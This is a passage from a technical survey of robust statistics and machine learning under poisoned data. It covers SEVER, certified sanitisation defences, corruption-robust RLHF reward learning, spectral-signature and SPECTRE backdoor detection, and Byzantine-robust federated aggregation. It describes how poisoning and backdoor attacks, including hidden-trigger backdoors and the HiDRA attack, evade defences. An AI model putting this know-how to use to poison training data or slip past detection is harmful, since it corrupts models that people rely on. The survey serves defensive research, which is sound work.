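For other problems, such as linear regression, the corresponding objectives can have arbitrarily bad stopping points however small ε is. Zhu and colleagues replace the gradient with a score they call a generalized quasi-gradient. If a weighting's average score is no higher than the clean data's, its objective is within a constant factor of the clean data's. A low-regret algorithm lowers the average score to that level, so it succeeds even where plain gradient descent would get stuck.

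### The hidden convex problem

*The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* arrives at one third by another route. For a weighting w, let F(w) be the largest eigenvalue of

(weighted second-moment matrix about μ) − Σ.

F is convex because μ is fixed. The learner cannot compute F because μ and, in general, Σ are unknown. It can compute a version that replaces μ with the weighted mean μ_w and Σ with a guess Σ̂. The analysis treats the slope of this function as an approximation to the slope of F.

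Let κ be the fraction of the data that the weights may discard, which is slightly more than ε, and let t be the distance between μ_w and the mean of the best weighting. Ignoring terms of order r, the certificate lemma implies that F(w) exceeds its minimum by at least

((1 − κ)/κ) · t².

At κ = 0.01, a mean that is off by half a standard deviation adds at least 99 × 0.25 ≈ 25 to F, so the hidden objective rises steeply away from the answer.

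Using μ_w instead of μ makes the slope inaccurate in two ways. It makes the current weighting look better than it is by up to about t², because any weighting has its smallest variance about its own mean. It also makes the best weighting look worse by up to t², because the algorithm measures that weighting from the wrong centre. Moving towards the best weighting still brings progress of at least about

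((1 − κ)/κ − 2) · t².

This is positive exactly when κ is below 1/3. The errors subtract 2 from a slope of 99 at κ = 0.01, but from a slope of only 2.33 at κ = 0.3.

In practice, the threshold on ε is lower than one third, because κ has to exceed ε. If the learner discards twice as many points as there are outliers, the theorem requires ε to be below 1/6. Using approximate eigenvectors lowers the threshold a little further. If the direction the algorithm finds captures only 90% of the largest eigenvalue, the limit on κ falls to 0.32.

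### Mirror descent on the weights

Mirror descent is a family of gradient methods that differ in how they measure the distance between old and new weights. Each step scores the points along the top eigenvector, as the filter does, and chooses the allowed weights that minimise

(weighted average score) + (distance from the old weights)/(step size).

This is Hedge, an exponential form of multiplicative weights, when the distance is Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the projected gradient descent of the 2020 papers when the distance is squared Euclidean. The paper adds a third distance, which mainly measures how far the weighted mean moves, and also analyses a version of the earlier multiplicative-weights algorithm. All four algorithms reach the rate r when Σ is known, or when the variance is the same in every direction, even if its value is unknown.

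For a general unknown covariance, the extra error of order √(ετ) from the previous section remains. With no guess (Σ̂ = 0), it can be as large as √ε times the largest standard deviation. For variances between 0.5 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the extra error is about 0.07, more than the whole rate of 0.042 in the Gaussian example.

These bounds apply to averages over many steps. For Hedge, gradient descent and multiplicative weights, the remaining optimisation error shrinks like T^(−1/4) after T steps, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. If the learner first removes distant points so that the rest have length at most 100, reducing the optimisation error to 0.04 in the Gaussian example takes about 300 million steps, with κ = 0.02 and constants ignored. The new distance improves the rate to T^(−1/2), but each step then requires solving a quadratic program over all n weights, and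 setting it up requires knowing ν₂. By the paper's formula, the guarantee for the new distance is better than Hedge's only after about 4 × 10²⁰ steps in this example.

Oliveira, Rico and Thompson ran much smaller simulations, drawing 500 Gaussian points in 5 or 10 dimensions and moving a fraction ε of them to a single point 3 standard deviations from the mean. They ran each method for 1,000 steps from equal weights and averaged the results over ten runs. Up to ε = 0.3, the estimates from all four methods were close to the average of the surviving clean points. Between 0.3 and 0.4, all four methods broke down. At 0.4, only the method with the new distance was more accurate than the plain average of the corrupted data.

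At ε = 0.45 and above, the largest variance in any direction was smaller under the final weights than in the clean data, but the mean was badly wrong. The optimisation had succeeded, but the low variance did not certify an accurate mean. At ε = 0.45 the learner keeps 275 of the 500 points, and up to 225 of them can be outliers with no spread because they share one location.

The breakdown near one third agrees with the theory, but the test used only one attack in low dimension, and its outliers, at distance 3, cannot push the estimate to infinity. The speed of convergence is weaker evidence for the theory. With the step sizes from the theorems, Hedge, gradient descent and multiplicative weights were still far from converged after 1,000 steps, so most of the comparisons used a faster schedule that the theory does not cover.

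### Small shifts of every point

These results assume that the inliers are unaltered samples from the true distribution. Badly calibrated sensors would violate this assumption by shifting every measurement slightly. Pittas and Pensia (2024), in *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions*, study an adversary who first moves every clean point and then replaces a fraction ε of them. The only limit on the first step is that, in every direction, the average absolute shift is at most ρ.

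This is a weak restriction in high dimension. Adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation ρ to every coordinate moves the points by only about 0.8ρ on average in any one direction, but moves each point a total distance of about ρ√d. Earlier work by Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee limited the average total distance instead, so applying their result here would introduce an extra factor of √d.

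Without outliers, the sample mean is still adequate, since the shifts move it by at most ρ. No estimator can avoid an error of this order, because the adversary can move every point by ρ in the same direction. Combining shifts with outliers is harder, because a limit on the average shift does not limit the variance. With a million points and ρ = 0.01, the adversary can move one point by 10,000 and leave the rest alone, which adds 100 to the variance. The shifted data are then not stable, and the guarantees of the earlier algorithms no longer seem to apply.

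Yet most of the shifted points still form a stable set. Along any direction, at most a fraction ε of the points can move further than ρ/ε, since otherwise the average shift would exceed ρ. Among the others, no shift is larger than ρ/ε and the average is at most ρ, so the average squared shift is at most

(ρ/ε) · ρ = ρ²/ε.

This is the variance tolerance of a stable set with parameter ρ. Pittas and Pensia prove that a single large subset is stable in all directions. If the original data are (ε, r)-stable, ε is below a small constant, and the learner raises its stability parameter to a multiple of r + ρ, then any algorithm that relies only on stability has error of order r + ρ.

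For sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε) + ρ, plus the usual sampling terms. With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, this expression is about 0.07. Pittas and Pensia show that existing polynomial-time algorithms achieve the optimal error for such data. Nietert and colleagues had suspected that no polynomial-time algorithm could, even under the more limited shifts they considered.

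### Distance to the clean sample's own mean

Even without an adversary, the sample mean differs from μ by about √(d/n). Every bound on the distance to μ includes this sampling error, so such a bound can greatly overstate how much an adversary changes the estimate.

For example, if the adversary changes one of n = 10,000 Gaussian points, the median can move only to a neighbouring data point, and points near the centre are about 2.5/n = 0.00025 apart. The usual guarantee is only that the old and new medians are both within about 1/√n = 0.01 of the true mean, which would allow the median to move by about that much.

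Iverson, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity*, directly measure how far corrupted data can move an estimate. Let X be a clean sample and let η be the fraction of points that the adversary may change. The empirical sensitivity of an estimator is the largest distance between its output on X and its output on any dataset Y that differs from X in at most ηn points. They average the square of this sensitivity over random clean samples and take the square root. If the estimator returns the sample mean on clean data, its sensitivity bounds the distance between the corrupted estimate and the mean of X.

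Low sensitivity alone is worthless, because an estimator that always returns zero has a sensitivity of zero. Iverson and colleagues therefore consider only estimators whose squared error on clean Gaussian data is of the optimal order d/n. They prove that the sensitivity of every such estimator is at least of order

η + √(ηd/n).

The second term arises even without a malicious adversary, when one of 1/η blocks of the sample is replaced with fresh draws from the same distribution. An accurate estimator's output must have a total variance of about d/n across samples. The Efron–Stein inequality bounds this variance by half the sum, over the blocks, of the average squared change in the output when one block is redrawn. Some block must therefore contribute a squared change of order ηd/n.

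The first term comes from shifting the mean. Samples from two Gaussians with means about η apart can agree in all but a fraction η of the points. An accurate estimator has to follow the mean, so changing that fraction of the points must move its output by about η. When η is smaller than √(d/n), the estimator's ordinary error could hide this movement in any single sample. Iverson and colleagues handle very small η with a separate argument, in which shifting a few random points is statistically indistinguishable from slightly shifting the whole sample.

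With n = 1,000,000 points, d = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the sampling error √(d/n) is 0.1, but both terms of the lower bound are 0.01. An estimator can therefore be off by 0.1 from the true mean while an adversary who controls 1% of the data changes its output by only about 0.02, up to constants and logarithms. A 2026 method by Chen, Ding, Majid and McKelvie makes this possible. It was designed to recover the clean sample's average, and Iverson and colleagues adapt it to match their lower bound up to logarithmic factors for η below 1/3. The version that matches the bound is not computationally efficient, and the efficient version has a worse rate.

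Stability alone does not give this result. It measures how far the means of large subsets of the data lie from μ, so its parameter r always includes the sampling error √(d/n). Empirical sensitivity compares two outputs of an estimator, so the sampling error common to both cancels. Applying the triangle inequality to a stability guarantee bounds the sensitivity only by order r, which is at least 0.1 in this example.

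## 2017 to 2026: learning from poisoned data with robust gradients and reward models

Training a model usually means choosing the parameters w that minimise the average loss over the training examples. The loss fᵢ(w) measures how badly the model fits example i, and its gradient ∇fᵢ(w) is the vector of its slopes with respect to the parameters. Gradient descent repeatedly moves w a small step against the average gradient until that average is close to zero. The examples influence the result only through this average, so someone who poisons a fraction ε of them is corrupting a mean. The methods of the earlier sections therefore apply to gradients as they did to data points.

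Mean estimation is an example, with fᵢ(w) = ½|w − xᵢ|². The gradient is w − xᵢ, and the average gradient is zero when w is the sample mean. In linear regression, the prediction for a label y is w·x and the loss is ½(w·x − y)², so the gradient is (w·x − y)x, the prediction error times the input.

### From a variance check to a trained model

Suppose an adversary has poisoned 1% of the examples, and training has stopped at a point w where the average gradient over all examples is zero. If the clean examples have an average gradient of length 0.5 there, the poisoned examples must cancel it. As with a shifted mean, this adds at least 24.5 to the average squared gradient in that direction, so a variance check will detect the attack if the clean gradients have a variance of about 1.

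Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, turned this observation into a general method. Write f̄(w) for the expected loss on clean data. They assume that, for every w the learner might consider,

- the gradients of the clean examples have variance at most σ² in every direction, and
- the average of these gradients is within σ√ε of the true gradient ∇f̄(w).

This is the bounded-covariance form of stability, with lengths measured in units of σ. In this section, δ is again the stability parameter and is of order √ε. The condition must hold at every w because the poisoned examples affect which w training ends at.

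The most direct way to use the assumption is to run gradient descent, replacing the average gradient at each step with a robust estimate. Prasad and colleagues independently proposed this in 2018. The method can rely on a slightly weaker assumption about the data, because the set of well-behaved clean examples may differ at each w. But it runs a filter at every step and doesn't keep track of which examples it has already removed. Diakonikolas and colleagues found it somewhat slower in practice than their main algorithm, SEVER, which filters only after training has finished.

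Both methods return a w at which the true gradient is small, of length at most g, where g is of order σ√ε. To see what this means for the loss, suppose that f̄ is strongly convex, so that its slope along any line rises by at least ξ per unit of distance. Let w* be the minimiser of f̄ and D its distance from w. Along the line from w to w*, the slope starts at −g or higher, rises by at least ξD, and ends at 0. Therefore ξD ≤ g, and

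D ≤ g/ξ.

Adding up the slopes along the line from w* to w bounds the excess loss f̄(w) − f̄(w*) by gD − ξD²/2, which is at most g²/(2ξ).

With σ = ξ = 1, ε = 0.01 and constant factors set to 1, the parameters are off by at most 0.1 and the loss by at most 0.005. For the squared distance ½|w − x|², this gives the familiar error of order √ε for data with bounded covariance. If f̄ is convex but not strongly convex, only the weaker bound gD holds, and the learner needs a limit on the size of w to use it.

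Linear regression is harder because the gradients vary more when w is further from the answer. For Gaussian inputs with identity covariance and noise of variance 1, the largest gradient variance works out to 1 + 2D². To deal with this, the algorithm is run several times, and the search region shrinks after each run. Starting from D = 10 at ε = 0.01, with constants again set to 1, the successive bounds on D are 1.42, 0.22 and 0.105, and they settle at about 0.101.

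The proofs require very different sample sizes for different problems. For linear regression with bounded fourth moments, the proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues requires about d⁵/ε² examples, which is 10¹⁴ for d = 100 and ε = 0.01. For the hinge and logistic losses, which are standard in classification, about d/ε examples are enough, but the guaranteed excess loss is of order ε^(1/4), or 0.32 at ε = 0.01.

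### SEVER

SEVER can be wrapped around any existing training procedure.

```
repeat:
    w ← train the model on T
    g(x) ← gradient of x's loss at w, minus the average gradient over T
    v ← direction in which the vectors g(x) vary most
    score(x) ← (v·g(x))²
    if the average score is at most a constant times σ²: return w
    remove each x whose score exceeds a random threshold
        between 0 and the largest score
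```

The proof follows that of the filter for means. With probability at least 9/10, the algorithm removes at most 11εn examples before it stops. When it stops, the remaining gradients have no excess variance in any direction, so by the certificate lemma their average is within order σ√ε of ∇f̄(w). Training has already made that average close to zero, so ∇f̄(w) is small too.

This theorem holds for non-convex losses as well, but then a small gradient does not imply a small loss.

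In their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that runs for a fixed number of rounds and removes a fixed fraction of the highest-scoring examples in each. The drug-design task was to predict the activity of compounds from 410 features, with 3,084 training examples. The spam task used 4,137 Enron emails, described by 5,116 features. The baselines included removing examples with unusual inputs, large losses or large gradients, and fitting models to random subsamples.

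| Task | Poison added | Error without poison | SEVER | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug design (mean squared error) | 10% | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51 to 2.33 |
| Spam (share misclassified) | 1% | 3% | 7.3% | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| Spam, two rounds of removal | 3% | 3% | 13.5% | higher |

In the regression tests, most baselines did worse than no defence. They removed mainly clean examples, which increased the outliers' share of the data. One baseline removed examples whose gradients were far from the average in any direction. It differed from SEVER only in that SEVER measures distance along the direction in which the gradients vary most, and it also failed to separate the outliers.

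The poor result at 3% came from 6 of the 48 attacks tested. The hinge loss is zero for an example that the model classifies correctly with enough margin, so the example's gradient is also zero. For this reason, SEVER could not detect some outliers in the first round and found them only after it had removed others. With three rounds instead of two, the error on all six attacks was at most 7.4%.

That fix came after the failure, and nobody redesigned the attacks to target the three-round version. Diakonikolas and colleagues generated the spam attacks with a method built to evade other defences, and chose the settings that hurt SEVER most. The theorem doesn't cover this experiment either, since at ε = 0.01 it would require roughly 500,000 emails. The results are good evidence that the top gradient direction reveals coordinated poison that simpler scores miss, but weaker evidence of how well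 SEVER works against an attacker who knows the defender is using it.

SEVER also depends on the clean gradients not having very large variance in any direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often have a few high-variance directions, and outliers can go undetected in them, as they can when the covariance is unknown.

### Certificates and the defences that failed

Before SEVER, a common defence was data sanitisation, which means deleting examples that look anomalous and training on the rest. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) showed how to put a single bound on the damage from all possible attacks on such a defence.

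Fix the region of examples that the defence lets through, and suppose the attacker adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones. For any parameters θ, let

U(θ) = (average clean loss of θ) + ε · (largest loss of θ on any example in the region).

Whatever the attacker adds, the total loss of θ on the training set, divided by n, is at most U(θ). The defender's trained model minimises the total loss, so the same bound holds for it. Losses are never negative, so its loss on the clean examples alone, divided by n, is also at most U(θ). The smallest value of U over all θ is therefore a certified upper bound on the trained model's clean loss under any attack.

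The certificate assumes that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the clean examples the defence deletes have little effect on the model. Computing it requires the clean data, so it is a tool for testing a defence in advance.

The first tests used an idealised defender who knows the true centre of each class and deletes examples far from it. Steinhardt and colleagues tried several attacks on two image tasks, distinguishing the digit 1 from 7 and dogs from fish. With 30% poison, none of these attacks raised the error above 4% on either task. The certified limits on the error were 7% and 10%. But on IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. These data have 89,527 features, many of them irrelevant, which gave the attacker much more room to place poison that the defender would not delete.

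In practice, a defender has to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data. With 5% poison or less, the image tasks were still safe. With 30%, the error on the digits rose from 1% to 40% because the defence estimated the centres with ordinary means. The poison shifted these means, which also moved the region of permitted examples. Steinhardt and colleagues concluded that outlier removal must itself be robust.

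A year later, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked five such defences. Each defence deleted a different kind of example, namely those far from their class centre, far from it along the line between the two class centres, far from their nearest neighbours, outside the main subspace of the data, or poorly fitted by the model. With 3% of the data poisoned, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. Most earlier attacks had ignored defences, and those that Koh and colleagues tested failed against all five.

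The defences wrongly assumed that a harmful example must look unusual on its own or have a high loss. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) describes sanitisation defences in general as sharing this weakness, because they rely on poison lying far from the clean data in the space of inputs or learned features. An attacker who coordinates the poisoned examples can make each of them look ordinary. Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation, which limits the influence of any single example, can make a model more vulnerable because the model is less able to fit the few poisoned examples separately.

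Their attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers would know. A person reading the poisoned emails might also have noticed something odd. But the strong contamination model gives the adversary nearly as much knowledge, and a stability guarantee still holds under that model because it assumes nothing about individual outliers. The certificate lemma concerns only the outliers' combined effect on the mean, which has to appear as excess variance. The subspace defence does nearly the opposite of a filter. It deletes examples with a large component outside the main directions of the data, while a filter flags examples far out along the top direction.

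### Regression with filtered inputs

Filtering every example's gradient is a general method, but it loses some accuracy in linear regression. In *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, Pensia, Jog and Loh (2021) showed that a classical estimator can be more accurate after one round of cleaning. In their model, the clean labels follow y = β*·x + z, where the noise z is independent of the input x.

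The estimator is Huber regression, which applies the penalty from Huber's 1964 estimator to the prediction errors. Each example contributes to the gradient its input x multiplied by its prediction error, with the error clipped to between −γ and γ. Clipping limits the harm from a wrong label, but one planted example can still move the estimate arbitrarily far because the length of x is unlimited. Pensia and colleagues therefore run the filter on the inputs, ignoring the labels, and then apply Huber regression to the remaining examples. Before filtering, they subtract the examples from one another in pairs to make the noise symmetric.

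Without an adversary, a weak form of stability is enough. It requires only that, for every subset keeping at least 1 − ε of the inputs, the sum of (v·x)² over the subset, divided by n, lies between two constants L and U in every direction v. The upper limit keeps the gradient at β* small. Symmetric noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so the examples' contributions mostly cancel, and what remains is of order γ√(Ud/n). The lower limit L guarantees enough curvature, since the examples whose errors escape clipping form a large subset. Dividing the gradient by the curvature bounds the error of the estimate by order

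(γ√U/L) · √(d/n).

An adversary breaks the cancellation because it sees the noise and can then delete the examples whose contributions would have balanced the others. It also chooses the labels of the examples it adds. After filtering, the noise in the remaining examples may no longer be independent of the inputs.

Consider how far a set R of εn examples can shift the average gradient along v. Each contributes at most γ|v·x|, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the shift is at most

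γ · √(ε · (1/n) Σ (v·x)²),

where the sum runs over R. Weak stability limits the average square only to U, which gives a shift of order γ√ε. Under full (ε, δ)-stability, R's share of the average square is at most 3δ²/ε, as in the earlier argument for means, so the shift is at most √3 · γδ. For Gaussian inputs at ε = 0.01, the two limits are about 0.1γ and 0.04γ. At ε = 0.0001 they are 0.01γ and 0.0005γ.

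The theorem for contaminated data has the same form. If the inputs have identity covariance and bounded k-th moments, for some k ≥ 4, the contamination adds an error of order γε^(1−1/k), and a sample size of order d log d is enough. For Gaussian inputs the added error is of order γε√log(1/ε), which is smaller by a factor of √log(1/ε) than that of earlier fast algorithms. If the covariance is unknown but within constant factors of the identity, the filter can guarantee only the weak condition, and the added error rises to order γ√ε. The d² barrier for unknown covariances suggests that no fast algorithm can do much better with fewer than about d² examples.

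The bound has no ε term if someone tampers with the inputs without seeing the noise and the labels still follow the linear model for the altered inputs. The noise then stays independent of the inputs, so its contributions still cancel. Poisoning adds no error beyond the usual sampling error, provided ε is below some constant.

Pensia and colleagues also studied least trimmed squares, which searches for the parameters and the subset of examples that fit each other best. A simple algorithm alternates between fitting the parameters to the current subset and choosing the examples they fit best. This algorithm also works if the data are filtered first, but its guarantee is weaker. If the noise has four bounded moments, the guaranteed contamination error is of order ε^(1/4), and nobody knows whether the method or the proof is what makes it this large.

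### Many tasks, some of them corrupt

Sometimes whole datasets are unreliable, as might happen when several hospitals train a model together and a few of them have bad records. In *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026) consider K tasks with n examples each, where an adversary controls a fraction ε of the tasks and the clean tasks may differ from one another.

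In the simplest case, every clean task has n Gaussian samples with a shared mean and variance 1 in every direction. The average of a clean task then has variance 1/n in every direction, so the K task averages are an ordinary contaminated sample scaled down by √n. The unavoidable contamination error is therefore of order ε/√n.

Many existing methods estimate a separate parameter for each task and penalize its distance from a common centre. Tian and colleagues prove that a broad class of these penalties leaves an error of at least order ε√(d/n). The usual penalty, which is proportional to distance, shows why, since it is equivalent to a multivariate Huber loss on the task averages. As the penalty shrinks, the centre approaches the geometric median of those averages, whose error was already known to grow like ε√d. Tian and colleagues also prove the same lower bound for methods that score each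 task and keep the low-scoring ones.

With d = 100, n = 100, ε = 0.1 and K = 10,000, these methods can be off by about 0.1, ignoring constants. The unavoidable contamination error and the sampling error √(d/(nK)) are each about 0.01.

The remedy is again to filter gradients. At every step, a filter combines the average gradients reported for each task. Tian and colleagues prove that this method matches their lower bounds up to logarithmic factors over a broad range of settings, if the losses are strongly convex near the solution and the gradients have sub-Gaussian tails. The method also estimates a separate parameter for each clean task, so a hospital with unusual patients can use its own estimate instead of a shared one.

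### Preference data and reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. A person sees two trajectories, each a record of H steps, and picks the better one. The learner estimates a reward function from many such choices, then looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that achieves a high reward. In the offline version, the learner has a fixed dataset and cannot try out new behaviour.

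In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (first posted in 2024), Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2026) let an attacker inspect the dataset and alter both the trajectories and the choices in a fraction ε of the comparisons. They call this Huber contamination, but it is the strong contamination model. Earlier work on corrupted offline reinforcement learning assumed that the learner sees the rewards directly.

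Each action in each state has a known feature vector φ with d coordinates and length at most 1, and its reward at step h is the linear function φ·θₕ, where θₕ is unknown. A trajectory of H steps then has Hd features. The probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another depends on x·θ, where x is the difference between their features and θ joins the θₕ into one vector, so learning the reward is a logistic regression on x.

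The basic algorithm splits the data into three parts. It uses the first part to robustly estimate the second-moment matrix of x, with the covariance methods described earlier. It then whitens the second part with this estimate and filters the result, which removes comparisons whose features have been altered in a way that could greatly distort the estimated reward.

The algorithm then fits θ by trimmed likelihood, the logistic counterpart of least trimmed squares. It keeps the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons with the highest likelihood under the current θ, refits θ to them, and repeats until the likelihood improves by less than ε². Whitening and filtering come first because trimming can handle reversed choices but not altered features. Finally, an existing robust method for offline reinforcement learning computes a policy from the estimated reward and the third part of the data.

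How good this policy is depends on what the dataset covers. If no trajectory in it turns left, the comparisons contain no information about the reward for turning left, with or without an attacker. Mandal and colleagues analyse three coverage assumptions. The table gives their large-sample bounds on the gap between the learned policy's total reward and the best possible, omitting constants and logarithms.

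| Coverage assumption | What the data must contain | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (ξ) | Variation of at least order ξ in every direction of feature space | (H³ + √(Hd)) · ε^(1−o(1))/ξ |
| Relative condition number (α) | Variation in the directions a good policy uses, short by at most a factor α | H²d√(αε) + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)(αε)^(1/4) |
| Generalised coverage ratio (ν) | Enough variation to reproduce a good policy's average features, as measured by ν | νH²d^(3/2)√ε |

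Uniform coverage gives the best dependence on ε because it identifies the reward in every direction. Under the weaker assumptions, many different rewards may fit the comparisons almost equally well. The algorithm then keeps all of these rewards in a confidence set and looks for a policy that does well under the least favourable one.

This search requires the slope of the best achievable reward with respect to θ. A standard robust method returns only the value, with an error f of order √ε. Estimating the slope from two such values at points a distance s apart gives an error of about f/s, plus about s from curvature. The best choice is s = √f, which leaves an error of order √f, or ε^(1/4). For the third row, Mandal and colleagues avoid this loss with a robust method that also returns the slope. It estimates the average features of a good policy using robust mean and covariance estimates.

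None of these bounds is independent of the dimension, and even the uniform bound depends on it more than is apparent from the formula. If trajectory features have length at most ℓ, their differences have squared length at most 4ℓ². This total is spread over Hd directions, so the direction with the least variation gets at most 4ℓ²/(Hd). Under the paper's definition, ξ is therefore at most 4ℓ/(Hd). With H = 10, d = 1,000 and ℓ = √10, ξ is at most 0.0013. The theorem also requires ε to be at most ξ/5, or about 0.00025. Bounded features limit the effect of outliers on averages, as the opening section showed, but they also leave little variation per direction to learn from.

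The factor written as ε^(1−o(1)) also contains e^(2ℓ), which the formula treats as a constant. For ℓ = √10 it is about 560.

The other bounds are also too large for most practical purposes. For H = d = 10, the total reward can vary by at most 63 under the paper's assumptions. At ε = 0.01, with α = ν = 1 and constants ignored, the bounds in the last two rows are about 132 and 316. They become informative only for much smaller ε, so they are useful mainly for showing how the error scales.

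The linear model leaves out most of what makes RLHF hard for large language models. Their reward models are neural networks that learn their own features, so the learner has no fixed feature vectors to whiten and filter, and poisoned comparisons can change the features. The algorithms for the weaker coverage assumptions also rely on the best achievable reward being a convex function of θ, which holds for linear rewards but not in general. People comparing chatbot answers usually judge the whole answer, and a reward for a whole trajectory may not be a sum of rewards for each step. When it isn't, finding the best policy is hard even with clean data.

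The model also gives all honest people the same reward function, so a minority with different preferences would look like contamination, as a few Turkish genomes did to the filter in the map of Europe. Mandal and colleagues tested their methods only in preliminary simulations on a large grid world with linear rewards, and left open how corruption affects the fine-tuning of a language model.

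## 2018 to 2026: neural networks, backdoors and the limits of the guarantee

A backdoor is harder to notice than an attack on overall accuracy, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) implanted backdoors using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 images of planes, each with one altered pixel and the false label "bird". The trained network still classified 92% to 93% of ordinary test images correctly, but labelled about 90% of planes with the altered pixel as birds.

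Their defence applies a variance check inside the network. It trains a network on the poisoned data and records each image's representation, the vector of activations in one of the later layers. Within each class, it scores every image as the filter does, by the squared distance of its representation from the class mean along the direction of greatest variance. It then removes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and trains a new network from scratch.

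The check works on representations because training amplifies whatever helps the network predict the label, and the trigger predicts the label perfectly. The signal was too weak to detect in the raw pixels. In two of the experiments, the poison raised the largest singular value of a class's representations by 35% and 85%. Tran and colleagues often removed every poisoned image, and the retrained networks misclassified triggered images at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's. They also tried robust optimisation methods that, like SEVER, look for outliers among gradients, but these did not reliably detect the poisoned images.

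### When the poison separates

The supporting theorem treats the clean and poisoned representations in a class as two distributions, each with variance at most σ² in every direction. The poisoned examples make up a fraction ε of the class. If the squared distance between the two means is at least 6σ²/ε, some cut-off along the top eigenvector has less than a fraction ε of the clean points above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned points below it.

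At ε = 0.05 the two means must be about 11σ apart. Poisoned examples at that distance shift the class mean by √(6ε) · σ, or 0.55σ, so the condition matches the order-√ε limit for data with bounded covariance. Poisoned examples that lie closer can escape detection, which is harmless in mean estimation because they barely move the mean. A backdoor defence, however, has to remove them, because the network can still learn the trigger from any that remain.

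The theorem also assumes that the two means are sufficiently separated, but the attacker can influence the distance between them because the network learns its representation from the poisoned data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) exploited this with poisoned images whose representations lay close to those of the target class. It tested the defence on 800 images, of which 100 were poisoned, and set it to flag 135. For most pairs of classes, the defence found none of the poisoned images, even though it was given the class to inspect.

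SPECTRE, a defence from 2021, addresses a different weakness: clean representations may vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the clean variance is 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and 5% of the points are poisoned and clustered 8 units out along the second axis. The poison raises the variance there to about 4, but the top eigenvector still points along the first axis. SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean covariance robustly and whitens the data with it, which makes the poisoned direction stand out, and then applies the quantum entropy scores described earlier.

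*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that the robust covariance estimate is necessary. Without whitening, a filter can choose the wrong direction and remove only clean points, which increases the poisoned fraction of the data. Whitening with the ordinary sample covariance also fails, because it makes the variance exactly 1 in every direction, including the poisoned one, so the top eigenvector is arbitrary.

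For Gaussian-like representations, knowing the covariance reduces the separation needed from order 1/√ε to order √log(1/ε) standard deviations. Ignoring constants, this is a drop from 4.5 to 1.7 standard deviations at ε = 0.05. But the fast covariance estimators need about d² points for d features, so 5,000 images would support only about 70 features.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) planted backdoors in distilled datasets, which compress a large training set into a few synthetic examples. Spectral signatures did not detect them, and SPECTRE separated the poisoned examples on some datasets but not on CIFAR-10. Spectral signatures are still used in other defences. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies the method for models that process computer code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough for attacks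 to succeed every time. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses a version of the spectral signature score in federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model without pooling their data.

### Millions of dimensions

In federated learning, each client computes a gradient from its own data, and a server averages the gradients to update the model. A malicious client can send any vector, so this is the strong contamination model with gradients as the data points. A robust average limits the damage at every step. But the dimension d is the number of parameters, which can be in the billions, while the number of gradients n may be a hundred or fewer.

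The usual implementations of the filter build the d × d covariance matrix and decompose it, which takes about d³ operations. For a small network with 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) parameters, the matrix has 69 billion entries and each round of filtering takes about 10¹⁶ operations. Practical versions therefore split the coordinates into blocks of, say, 1,000 and filter each block separately.

Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, showed that filtering the gradient in blocks of 1,000 coordinates makes the error grow with dimension again, as it does for the coordinate-wise median. The error after filtering can be of order √ε in each block. The squared errors of the blocks add up, so the total error is of order √(εd/1,000). For 2¹⁸ parameters there are 263 blocks, and the total is about 16 times the error of a single block. For 2²⁷ parameters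 it is about 366 times. Their attack, HiDRA, comes close to the largest possible error in every block at once. With 20% of the gradients corrupted, it reduced the accuracy of some models from over 80% to below 10%, whereas earlier attacks had reduced it by less than 5 percentage points.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational bottleneck is fundamental, because a fast robust average could also be used to quickly find an approximate direction of greatest variance. But this seems too pessimistic for a small number of gradients. They mention approximate methods that take about n²d operations, which is under 3 billion for 100 gradients with 2¹⁸ parameters. The repeated multiplications described earlier also find the top eigenvector without building the covariance matrix.

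### RandEigen

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) compresses the gradients to avoid working in blocks. Its algorithm, RandEigen, multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix, which maps d coordinates to about 100 log d. For 2²⁷ parameters, each gradient shrinks from 134 million numbers to about 1,900. With high probability, this kind of projection changes the distances between gradients by no more than about 10%. The algorithm then filters the compressed vectors and averages the full gradients corresponding to those that remain.

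```
Y ← random projection of the gradients X
repeat:
    v, ν ← top eigenvector and eigenvalue of the covariance of Y
    if ν has changed by less than 0.001% since the last round: stop
    if at most (1 − 5ε)n gradients remain, or after 2εn rounds: stop
    score(y) ← |v·(y − mean of Y)|
    remove each y, and its gradient in X, with probability
        score(y) / (largest score)
return the mean of X
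```

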